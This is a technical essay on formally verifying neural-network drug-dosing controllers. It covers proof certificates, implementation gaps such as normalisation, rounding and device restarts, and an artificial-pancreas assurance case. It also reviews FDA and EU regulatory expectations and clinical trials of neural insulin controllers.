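A solver that finds a violation returns an input, and anyone can run the network on it to confirm the result. If the solver finds none, it can instead record its reasoning in a certificate. The controller with a one-unit threshold, which computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-2)$ for a request $x$ between 0 and 3, gives a small example. Suppose the claim is that the dose never exceeds 1.2 units, which the triangle method could not prove. If $a$ and $b$ are the outputs of the two ReLUs, the certificate has one split:

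- If the first unit is off, then $a=0$ and $b\ge0$, so the dose $a-b$ is at most 0.
- If the first unit is on, then $a=x-1$ and $b\ge x-2$, so the dose is at most 1.

Neither case allows a dose above 1.2. A checker only has to confirm that the cases cover everything, that each fact follows from the network's definition, and that the sums are right, regardless of how the solver found the split. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the general form, a tree of such splits with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. Multiplying the network's equations by these multipliers and adding the results gives an expression that must equal zero, but the bounds on the variables force it below zero.

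Certificates can become very large because their size depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of units, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). The checker also has to be trustworthy. Marabou checks its own certificates with a built-in checker, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025).

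*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining Marabou with a separate program that manages the splits, and by writing the proof in a standard format, Alethe, that an independent program called Carcara can check. Carcara is not formally verified, but it is much smaller than PICID and calculates without rounding. It accepted more than 99% of PICID's proofs. PICID gave a wrong answer on one query, and the proof mechanism indicated the steps that could have caused it. The proofs leave out the simplifications that PICID makes before the search starts. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for such proofs, and it can handle only small networks.

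Existing software can rebuild Alethe proofs in the theorem prover Isabelle and some of them in Rocq, so Vancomycert's axiom could eventually become a checked result. Sirman and colleagues plan work in this direction. PICID handles ReLU networks, the kind Vancomycert uses, but nobody appears to have tested whether a certificate for 192 units over the whole patient range would be a manageable size.

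Another approach is to prove the verification method itself correct. *TorchLean* (2026) does this for interval bounds in the proof assistant Lean, and also includes basic versions of the tighter linear bounds. A full Lean version of $\alpha,\beta$-CROWN is still in progress. Interval bounds alone were too loose even for the capped dose.

Certificates like PICID's rule out errors from rounding in the verifier, but they don't account for rounding on the pump, because they describe a network that computes with exact real numbers.

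### The code around the network

Networks usually receive normalised inputs, meaning that software subtracts an average from each measurement and divides by a standard deviation. Sirman and colleagues included this step in their specification, so their proof covers readings in clinical units. However, the averages and standard deviations come from files, and the device has to use the same values.

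Suppose the file gives an average concentration of 10 mg/L and a standard deviation of 4, and a software update changes the average to 12. A reading of 16 mg/L then becomes 1.0 instead of 1.5, and the network treats 1.0 as 14 mg/L. The dose condition allows 387 mg at 14 mg/L but only 258 mg at 16. If the network gave the full 387 mg, the sum would reach 22 mg/L, above the limit of 20, even though the network had not changed.

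Units can cause the same problem. Sirman and colleagues state the concentration range in mmol/L, but laboratories usually report vancomycin in mg/L, and 20 mg/L is about 0.014 mmol/L. Both are plain numbers in the specification, so no tool in the chain would detect a mix-up.

Software or staff may also change the dose after the network has chosen it. If a pharmacy prepares vancomycin in steps of 250 mg and rounds doses to the nearest step, a dose of 387 mg, permitted at 14 mg/L, becomes 500 mg, and the sum reaches 21.75 mg/L. Rounding down would keep the guarantee.

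### Missed updates and restarts

The simple drug loop, in which the next concentration is $0.5c+0.5u$ and the network sets $u=\mathrm{ReLU}(30-2c)$, kept concentrations between 8 and 12 mg/L indefinitely. A single missed update can push the concentration above 12. From 8 mg/L the network sets $u=14$, and the concentration rises to 11. If the processor then misses an update and the pump repeats the 14, the concentration reaches 12.5. If the processor never recovers, the concentration approaches 14. A proof can account for missed updates by allowing the loop to keep the last rate at any reading, up to a fixed number of times in a row.

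The vancomycin theorem still holds if doses are late, but not if they are early. Daggitt and colleagues think it plausible that a real device could keep to the minimum interval, but a device that restarts and forgets its last dose would not. If it restarted half an hour after giving the example patient 517 mg at 12 mg/L, the condition would allow another 299 mg, and the concentration would peak at about 22 mg/L. To prevent this, the device can store the time of each dose in memory that survives a power cut and refuse to give another before the minimum interval has passed.

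### Retraining

A proof about one set of weights doesn't carry over to another, however similar the two networks are. Vehicle guards against accidental swaps by storing a hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever the network file does. When someone checks the proof in Agda or Rocq, Vehicle compares the stored hash with the current file's hash. It doesn't do this for Isabelle or Imandra, so a developer using either one could retrain a network and keep using the old theorem without a warning.

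The hash identifies the file that Marabou received. If the developer then converts that file into code for the pump, for instance by quantising it, comparing hashes doesn't cover the converted version.

### An assurance case for a learned artificial pancreas

An assurance case can record which of these gaps have been closed and with what evidence. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, presents a preliminary one for an artificial pancreas in which a neural network forecasts glucose and a separate algorithm sets the dose. Its main claim is that this controller is safe and effective in treating the patient. That claim rests on the claims that the dosing algorithm is safe if the forecasts are accurate and that the forecasting network is itself safe and effective. The case divides the claim about the network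 into its development and its deployment.

In the case, the letter P marks every point that depends on the patient. These include the description of the network, the thresholds in its requirements and the training data. A developer fills in each marked point for one person or for a population. Bagheri and colleagues chose a population and simulated 30 virtual patients for 40 days each. They discarded ten of the patients because their records contained negative glucose values.

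| Claim | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are accurate | test on held-back simulated data | typical error 3.03 mg/dL, threshold 12 |
| Forecasts follow known physiology | formal verification | every property failed at first |
| Forecasts work for varied patients | proposed test on separate virtual patients | none reported |
| Training data are sufficient | comparison with a list of requirements | no exercise, no older people, few highs or lows |
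| Dosing is safe if forecasts are accurate | assumed to have had expert review | not examined |
| Deployment is safe | none | left undeveloped |

The forecasting network takes 12 readings each of glucose, insulin and meals, and predicts glucose over the next 30 minutes. The formal checks used the solver nnenum, with input ranges taken from the data. Bagheri and colleagues conclude from the failed checks that a network with small average errors may still not have learned the body's behaviour. Some of the failures probably come from flaws in the properties being checked. The property "insulin takes time to act" requires that, after a dose, the last forecast lies between 70 and 180 mg/dL and all the earlier ones lie outside that range. A correct forecast for someone who stays at 120 mg/dL would violate it.

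They then narrowed the ranges and adjusted the thresholds by trial and error until some properties held. One property is that a meal raises the forecast above 200 mg/dL when all 12 glucose readings are exactly 180 and the insulin and meal entries are also fixed. This covers a single input, so running the network once would be enough to check it. The property failed when the readings could vary from 180 to 183. Another property is that the forecast stays at or below 230 when the readings are between 211 and 220 and the insulin dose is large. This could hold even if the forecast rose after the dose, so it doesn't show that the network has learned that insulin lowers glucose. The two-copy test in the 2020 predictor study checks that directly.

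Bagheri and colleagues repeated the checks on a larger network, and the verdict changed for four of the eight properties they list, in both directions. One check on the larger network took Marabou 16 days, which is too long for a developer who retrains often to wait each time.

The weakest part of the argument is the link between the forecasts and the dosing algorithm. The algorithm's safety depends on accurate forecasts, but the evidence for their accuracy is an average error of 3 mg/dL, which doesn't limit how large a single error can be. Only about 250 of the simulated readings (0.11%) were low, so the average hardly reflects the situations in which a wrong forecast does the most harm.

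Evidence about rounding, normalisation and timing would belong under the deployment claim. Bagheri and colleagues leave that claim open because it needs other techniques, such as checks while the device is running. One easy addition would be to feed the same stored readings to the verified network file and to the pump's own processor and compare the doses. This would expose many conversion mistakes, though it would test only a sample of readings.

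## The evidence regulators accept

Regulators separate design verification, which shows that a device meets its specification, from design validation, which shows that a device built to that specification meets its users' needs. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) uses these definitions and recommends that manufacturers of closed-loop devices submit evidence of both.

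A formal proof is a form of verification. If the specification is that glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL in a given patient model, a proof establishes only that. Validation covers whether the model resembles the people who will wear the pump and whether a user can act on an alarm at night. The vancomycin case showed that a network could meet its proven limit and still treat patients badly.

FDA also applies the terms "verification" and "validation" to the patient model itself. Verification checks that the software solves the model's equations correctly, while validation compares the model's predictions with data that nobody used to build it. A "formally verified" controller in a research paper may therefore depend on a patient model that nobody has validated in FDA's sense.

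### FDA's closed-loop guidance

The 2023 guidance covers insulin pumps, anaesthesia machines, ventilators that adjust oxygen or PEEP, and systems that control blood pressure or body temperature. Its recommendations are not binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law, but it must still verify and validate the design. Since 2 February 2026, US quality-system rules have incorporated ISO 13485, the international standard for medical-device quality management.

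The guidance never mentions formal verification, reachable sets or theorem provers. The closest it comes is a short passage on "analytical assessments", which are calculations on a mathematical model of the patient's response. Its example is phase and gain margin, which measure how much extra delay or amplification a linear loop can take before it becomes unstable. FDA recommends that manufacturers who rely on an analytical method explain why it suits the device, state its limitations, and describe how safety mechanisms and fallback modes make up for them.

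A reachability proof could follow that outline. For the 2017 proof about the multi-basal insulin controller, the limitations would include a single set of patient parameters, a fitted meal curve and sensor errors of at most 10 mg/dL. The manufacturer would then have to explain what the pump does when a sensor is off by 25 mg/dL. This step takes the most work, because the manufacturer needs a response for every assumption that might fail.

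One of the verification activities that FDA lists as possible comes close to the "for every" form of a proof. It is a sensitivity analysis showing that the device meets its specifications "across all combinations of adjustable parameter values". Four settings with 20 values each make 160,000 combinations, even with the patient and meals held fixed. A simulator can run that many cases, but it can't also cover every patient and meal for each combination. A verifier can instead treat the settings as extra inputs with stated ranges.

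The clauses of the general safety formula correspond fairly well to what FDA recommends that manufacturers document.

| Part of the guarantee | Evidence FDA recommends |
|---|---|
| Range of patients | variation between patients and within one patient, from normal and worst-case clinical conditions |
| Disturbances | meals, movement, other drugs, other closed loops on the same patient |
| Sensor error | accuracy across the measuring range, delay, drift, artefacts, missing readings |
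| Acceptable states | validation that the specified response supports safe and effective use |
| Patient model | comparison with independent experimental or clinical data |
| Controller | tests of the finished device, including its fallback modes and alarms |

**Sensors.** A sensor that is accurate enough for a person to read may not be accurate enough to drive a pump, so FDA recommends setting a sensor's specifications according to its role in the control loop. *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* (Al-Faruque, 2023) traces two of the listed sensor risks to manufacturers' comments on the draft. GE asked FDA to include calibration drift, and Medtronic's respiratory business asked it to include sensor failure. Both are hard to fit into a single error bound, as seen with drift in the Dexcom error model.

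FDA also recommends that manufacturers look at recalls and injury reports for any marketed component they build in. A pump maker whose system accepts the FreeStyle Libre 3 would have to consider the recall described earlier and say how its pump responds to a sensor that reads low for days.

FDA treats differences between patients and changes within one patient, such as daily rhythms and disease progression, as separate hazards. A proof that holds each patient's parameters constant covers only the first. FDA also lists effects on variables the device doesn't control, such as the fall in blood pressure under anaesthetics. A proof about a propofol controller that covers only depth of anaesthesia would not address that hazard.

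Wide patient ranges make proofs fail, as the Bergman example showed. A manufacturer can narrow the range by narrowing the intended population, but it then has to tell users. FDA recommends that the labelling describe the patient conditions, disturbances and device settings for which the manufacturer validated the device. A proof's assumptions would fit there too, provided someone translates those such as "glucose effectiveness of at least 0.02 per minute" into terms a clinician can check at the bedside.

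**Fallback modes.** FDA gives the example of a device that, if its sensor disconnects, alerts the user and continues at a preset rate without feedback. The manufacturer should allow for the user's reaction time, training and access to the controls, and should test with users to show that relying on them to step in is adequate. Those tests establish how long the fallback must stay safe, a figure required for the proof.

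**Limits on delivery.** FDA recommends that designers consider limits on each dose, the rate of change, and the total delivered, including drug that the body has not yet responded to (called insulin on board in an insulin pump). A guard like the one described earlier could enforce all of these limits.

**Models and hardware.** FDA generally expects the model used to evaluate a controller to differ from the one used to design it. The design model can be simple, but the evaluation model should include more of the body's responses. Singh and colleagues' insulin study happens to follow this pattern, with a theorem for a three-variable model and tests on a 13-variable one.

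Manufacturers can also connect the real device to a simulated patient in real time, which FDA calls hardware-in-the-loop testing. This would catch many of the faults that a proof about the network cannot, such as a wrong normalisation file or a processor that responds too late. The test rig adds its own errors and delays, so FDA recommends measuring them.

Under FDA guidance, animal tests should address only what analysis, bench tests and clinical studies cannot, and FDA invites manufacturers to propose alternatives to animal tests. The guidance recommends that clinical trials record what happens when faults occur and users have to take over, but it gives no other specific recommendations for trials because the devices vary so much.

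FDA says the guidance is not meant to give specific recommendations on machine learning, and suggests that developers discuss such designs with the agency before submitting. It still lists what to describe about a learned controller: its architecture, its training, how the developers divided the data, and why the patients in the data represent the intended ones. These descriptions don't bound what the network can output. A developer could fully describe the M2 glucose predictor under these headings without revealing that its glucose forecast can rise with insulin.

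### Glucose sensors and controllers as separate products

FDA authorises glucose sensors, insulin pumps and dosing algorithms separately so that people can combine products from different manufacturers. A controller's developer may therefore not know every sensor its algorithm will work with. FDA's rule for integrated continuous glucose monitors, the kind that are allowed to send readings to a dosing algorithm, sets a minimum accuracy. A clinical study has to show with 95% confidence that a monitor achieves at least the percentages below.

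| Sensor reading | Close to the reference | Not grossly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 70 mg/dL | over 85% within 15 mg/dL | over 98% within 40 mg/dL |
| 70 to 180 mg/dL | over 70% within 15% | over 99% within 40% |
| Above 180 mg/dL | over 80% within 15% | over 99% within 40% |

These requirements apply to shares of readings and don't limit the worst error. A sensor can meet the middle row with nearly 1% of its readings, or almost three a day, wrong by more than 40%. In the earlier example, the sensor shows 125 mg/dL when the patient is at 70, an error of 79%. Such an error would be rare in a compliant sensor, but the requirements don't rule it out.

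Two of the rule's requirements are closer to hard bounds. No reading above 180 mg/dL may correspond to a true value below 70, and no reading below 70 may correspond to a true value above 180. If these requirements held for every reading, a controller that gave extra insulin only when the reading was above 180 could never give it to someone whose true value was below 70. But the study checks them only on the sensors it tested, so it can't rule out a manufacturing fault in a later batch.

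FDA introduced a separate rule for interoperable controllers with Tandem's Control-IQ in December 2019. The rule requires reliable, secure communication with the pump and sensor, and clinical data that represent the intended users. A proof could support an application under this rule but could not replace the clinical data.

### When a simulation counts as evidence

FDA recommends the ASME V&V 40 standard for judging simulations. Under this standard, the evidence a model needs depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how serious a wrong decision would be. A simulation that helps a developer choose between two controller settings therefore needs less support than one that replaces an experiment. A separate FDA guidance of November 2023 applies the same reasoning to device submissions in general.

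A safety proof would usually require strong validation of the patient model, however rigorous the theorem is. If a manufacturer argues from a theorem alone that glucose cannot fall below 54 mg/dL, the argument relies entirely on the model, and an error could kill someone. The model needs less validation if the manufacturer offers the proof alongside a clinical trial, as evidence that the trial didn't miss a rare combination of events.

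FDA recommends validating a model by assessing the physiological processes it leaves out, showing that they are unlikely to affect the result, and quantifying how the result changes when the main parameters vary. The first of these would be difficult for proofs based on the Bergman model, because it leaves out insulin's slow absorption from under the skin.

In January 2008, the FDA accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal trials of closed-loop insulin control. That version underestimated low glucose, but human trials still followed under clinicians' supervision, which gave them a chance to catch such errors before anyone relied on the controller at home.

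The precedent suggests a use for proofs, although it does not mention them. A theorem about the equations the FDA accepted, covering the same population of virtual patients, would strengthen a step that regulators already recognise. No such theorem appears to exist yet, even for Singh and colleagues' explicit formulas.

### AI guidance and retrained controllers

FDA's general guidance on learned software, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a draft marked "not for implementation" in July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes it as covering the content of marketing applications and the design, deployment and maintenance of AI-enabled devices. FDA had placed the final version on its B-list, the lower of two priority lists for device guidance. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that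 AI is again among the guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 concerns generative AI, which would not ordinarily include a network that outputs a single insulin dose. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper sets no regulatory expectations. Its idea of scaling scrutiny to a device's clinical significance and autonomy would also suit dosing devices, and a closed-loop pump would rank high on both.

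The rules on retraining are more developed. A manufacturer generally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, and new weights in a dosing network could do that. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review such changes in advance. Knobbe Martens, another law firm, describes the plan as a document stating which modifications the manufacturer will make and how it will assess them. If a retrained network stays within the plan and passes its tests, the manufacturer can release it without another submission.

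FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans in December 2024, adding a section on version control, according to RAPS (2024), a professional society for regulatory staff. FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

A formal check would fit well into such a plan because it has a definite pass mark that the manufacturer can set before retraining. For Vancomycert, the plan could require that Marabou find no counterexample for the new weights, since the Rocq proof would not change. The plan would also have to specify what happens if the solver runs out of time. The safe choice is to count that as a failure and keep the old network. Vehicle's stored hash could show which file passed, if the plan extended the hash to cover the converted code on the pump.

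Passing the check would not be enough, however. Suppose the manufacturer retrains the network to treat adolescents as well as adults. The old query would still run, but its patient ranges might exclude the new patients. The manufacturer would need to justify new ranges and rerun the proof with them, and FDA would probably treat a new patient group as a change outside the plan. The manufacturer would also still need to run ordinary performance tests on fresh data, because the check covers only overdoses.

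### Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation places closed-loop systems in class III, its highest risk class, when they are active therapeutic devices whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines the treatment. This is stricter than in the US, where the FDA put interoperable glucose controllers in its middle class. Before a class III device can go on sale in the EU, a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national government, examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation.

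Manufacturers have to show that the software performs reliably and repeatably, and that they developed it according to the state of the art, including verification and validation. The regulation doesn't prescribe a method, so manufacturers can submit a proof but don't have to. Class III devices also need clinical investigations, with limited exceptions such as some modifications of a manufacturer's existing device.

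The AI Act adds a second set of duties for high-risk systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under listed EU safety laws, such as the Medical Device Regulation, and needs a third-party assessment. A neural controller with frozen weights counts as AI under the Act's definition, which does not require a system to keep learning after release.

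The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have risk management, suitable training data, automatic logs, human oversight, and appropriate accuracy and robustness. It sets no numerical threshold for accuracy or robustness. A proof of a dose bound would be direct evidence of robustness over the input range it covers. The human oversight requirement is harder to meet for a pump that doses its user every five minutes during sleep.

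The Omnibus, an amending law that took effect in July 2026, postponed the start of these duties from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover. Until then, a manufacturer of a neural insulin controller mainly follows the Medical Device Regulation. The Act also has a counterpart to the US change plans. A change that the manufacturer specified in advance and the first assessment covered doesn't count as a substantial modification, so it doesn't require a new assessment.

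### What the standards demand

Regulators in the US and Europe rely on technical standards, which manufacturers can follow to show they meet the law. Besides ISO 14971 on risk management, three standards matter most for a neural dosing controller.

| Standard | Subject | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 60601-1-10 | closed-loop controllers | specified response times and overshoot, an analysis of disturbances, a fallback mode, logs of the loop's variables |
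| IEC 62304 | medical software | a documented development process, with stricter steps where a failure could cause death or serious injury |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | robustness of neural networks | a method for choosing, applying and managing formal methods to prove robustness properties |

The disturbance analysis in IEC 60601-1-10 would supply much of what a formal proof needs. A manufacturer following the standard already has to list what can disturb the control loop, and a verifier needs the same list with a limit on each disturbance.

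IEC 62304 fits neural networks less well. For the most dangerous software, it requires developers to write and check a detailed design for each software unit, but none of the ReLU units in the University of Virginia's network has a purpose that a developer could write down and test. The code that runs the network is ordinary software and can follow the standard. The network's weights came from training, so they need other evidence, which could be a proof about the network's input-output behaviour.

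ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only one of these standards that directly addresses formal methods for neural networks. Robustness often means that small changes in the input don't change the output much. This is useful for a dosing network because sensor noise should not cause large changes in the dose. But a controller that always gives every patient the same dose is perfectly robust in this sense, so the manufacturer still has to choose the property that protects the patient.

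### Neural insulin controllers in people

*Closed-loop therapy* found six approved closed-loop systems on the market. Their algorithms are usually MPC, PID or fuzzy logic, which uses graded if-then rules. People have used the University of Virginia's neural controllers in trials.

The first was the Neural-Net Artificial Pancreas (NAP), a network trained to imitate the university's MPC controller. According to *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, adults who already used automated insulin delivery spent two 20-hour sessions in a hotel, one with the network and one with the original controller, in random order. The registry entry, reproduced on trials.co, gives a target of 15 people completing the trial and lists the device as not approved or cleared by the FDA.

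| Measure | Network | Original MPC |
|---|---|---|
| Time at 70–180 mg/dL | 86.08% | 87.25% |
| Time below 70 mg/dL | 1.88% | 1.79% |
| Average glucose | 130.0 mg/dL | 132.3 mg/dL |
| Time to compute a dose | 1.4 ms | 8.3 ms |

After adjustment, the difference in time in range was 0.63 percentage points. The researchers also ran both algorithms in the background on identical inputs, and the insulin rates differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour, about 3% of a background rate of one unit an hour. This comparison is more informative than the glucose results because it removes day-to-day differences. The trial was too small to formally establish that the network is no worse, and the NAP team called for external safety supervision of such "black-box" controllers.

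The second trial tested a much smaller network in AIDANET, a system designed to work without meal announcements. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of a Smaller Network Version of AIDANET* describes about 36 hours in a hotel followed by a week at home with remote monitoring. *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reports the results for six adults with type 1 diabetes, who spent seven days on AIDANET and seven on their usual care, a commercial hybrid system.

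Time in range was 66.4% with AIDANET and 63.3% with usual care. Time below 70 mg/dL was 1.6% with AIDANET and 0.9% with usual care, or about 23 and 13 minutes a day. With six participants, either difference could be due to chance. Participants also spent one day counting carbohydrate, with 57.1% time in range, and one day using a simplified "Easy Bolus", with 70.5%, but one day is too little data to judge either option.

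Nobody had a serious adverse event in 42 days of use, but the true rate could still be as high as about one every 14 days (95% upper bound). The pilot was designed to establish feasibility, and larger studies are under way or complete. *AI-Based Fully Closed Loop (FCL) Achieves Improved Glycemia vs. Hybrid Closed Loop*, a conference abstract, describes 34 people aged 14 and over at three sites. TrialX's *A Randomized Parallel Clinical Trial of AIDANET* listed a home trial in adults as recruiting in August 2026. UCSF's *Safety and Feasibility Testing of AIDANET in Children Age 6-13 Years* includes a tighter glucose goal, which makes protection against low glucose more important.

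Another trial compared two exercise-aware insulin systems that both used a recurrent network as a safeguard, to forecast low glucose and suspend the pump. Time below 70 mg/dL during a 12-hour clinic session was 1.3% with one system and 2.5% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Because both systems had the same safeguard, the trial can't show whether the network helped.

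### What a proven bound would add

The AIDANET network is 11 Kb, down from about 3,500 Kb in the previous version. 99% of its small automatic doses were within 31.7 mU (thousandths of a unit) of the original algorithm's. The *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* review is unclear about whether "original" means the MPC controller or the larger network. The 99% figure comes from a retrospective analysis, so it covers only situations that have already occurred.

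A proof would replace the percentage with a maximum. If $N(x)$ is the small network's dose and $\kappa(x)$ the original's, the statement to prove is

$$|N(x)-\kappa(x)|\le\delta\quad\text{for every }x\in\mathcal X,$$

where $\mathcal X$ is the set of all glucose and insulin histories the device may meet. The new loop would then behave like the old one with a pump that is wrong by at most $\delta$ at each dose. Evidence that the old controller tolerates such a pump error would carry over to the network, including evidence from its trials if they covered errors of that size.

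The size of $\delta$ still matters. Suppose the proven $\delta$ were 31.7 mU and the network gave that much extra every five minutes, or 0.38 units an hour. In the Bergman model with typical parameters, a patient resting at 80 mg/dL would settle at about 72 if nothing corrected the error, and the patient whose $P_3$ is three times larger would settle at about 61. A working controller would normally cut the dose as glucose fell, but the proof would have to include that response.

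The network's small size may make the calculation feasible. If "Kb" means kilobytes and each weight takes four bytes, the network has at most about 2,800 weights, less than a third as many as the vancomycin network that Marabou checked. Comparing it with the original is harder because a solver would need both in the same problem, much as the 2020 predictor study put two copies of a network side by side. The larger network would add several hundred thousand weights on the same assumptions. An MPC controller would add the conditions that define its optimal dose, which a solver can encode with binary variables if the patient model is linear and the penalties are quadratic.

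The pilot also found that the two algorithms' doses never differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL, and this agreement would be simpler to guarantee. If the original algorithm always stops the pump below that level, a few lines of code after the network could enforce the same rule for every input, and a reviewer could check that code by reading it.
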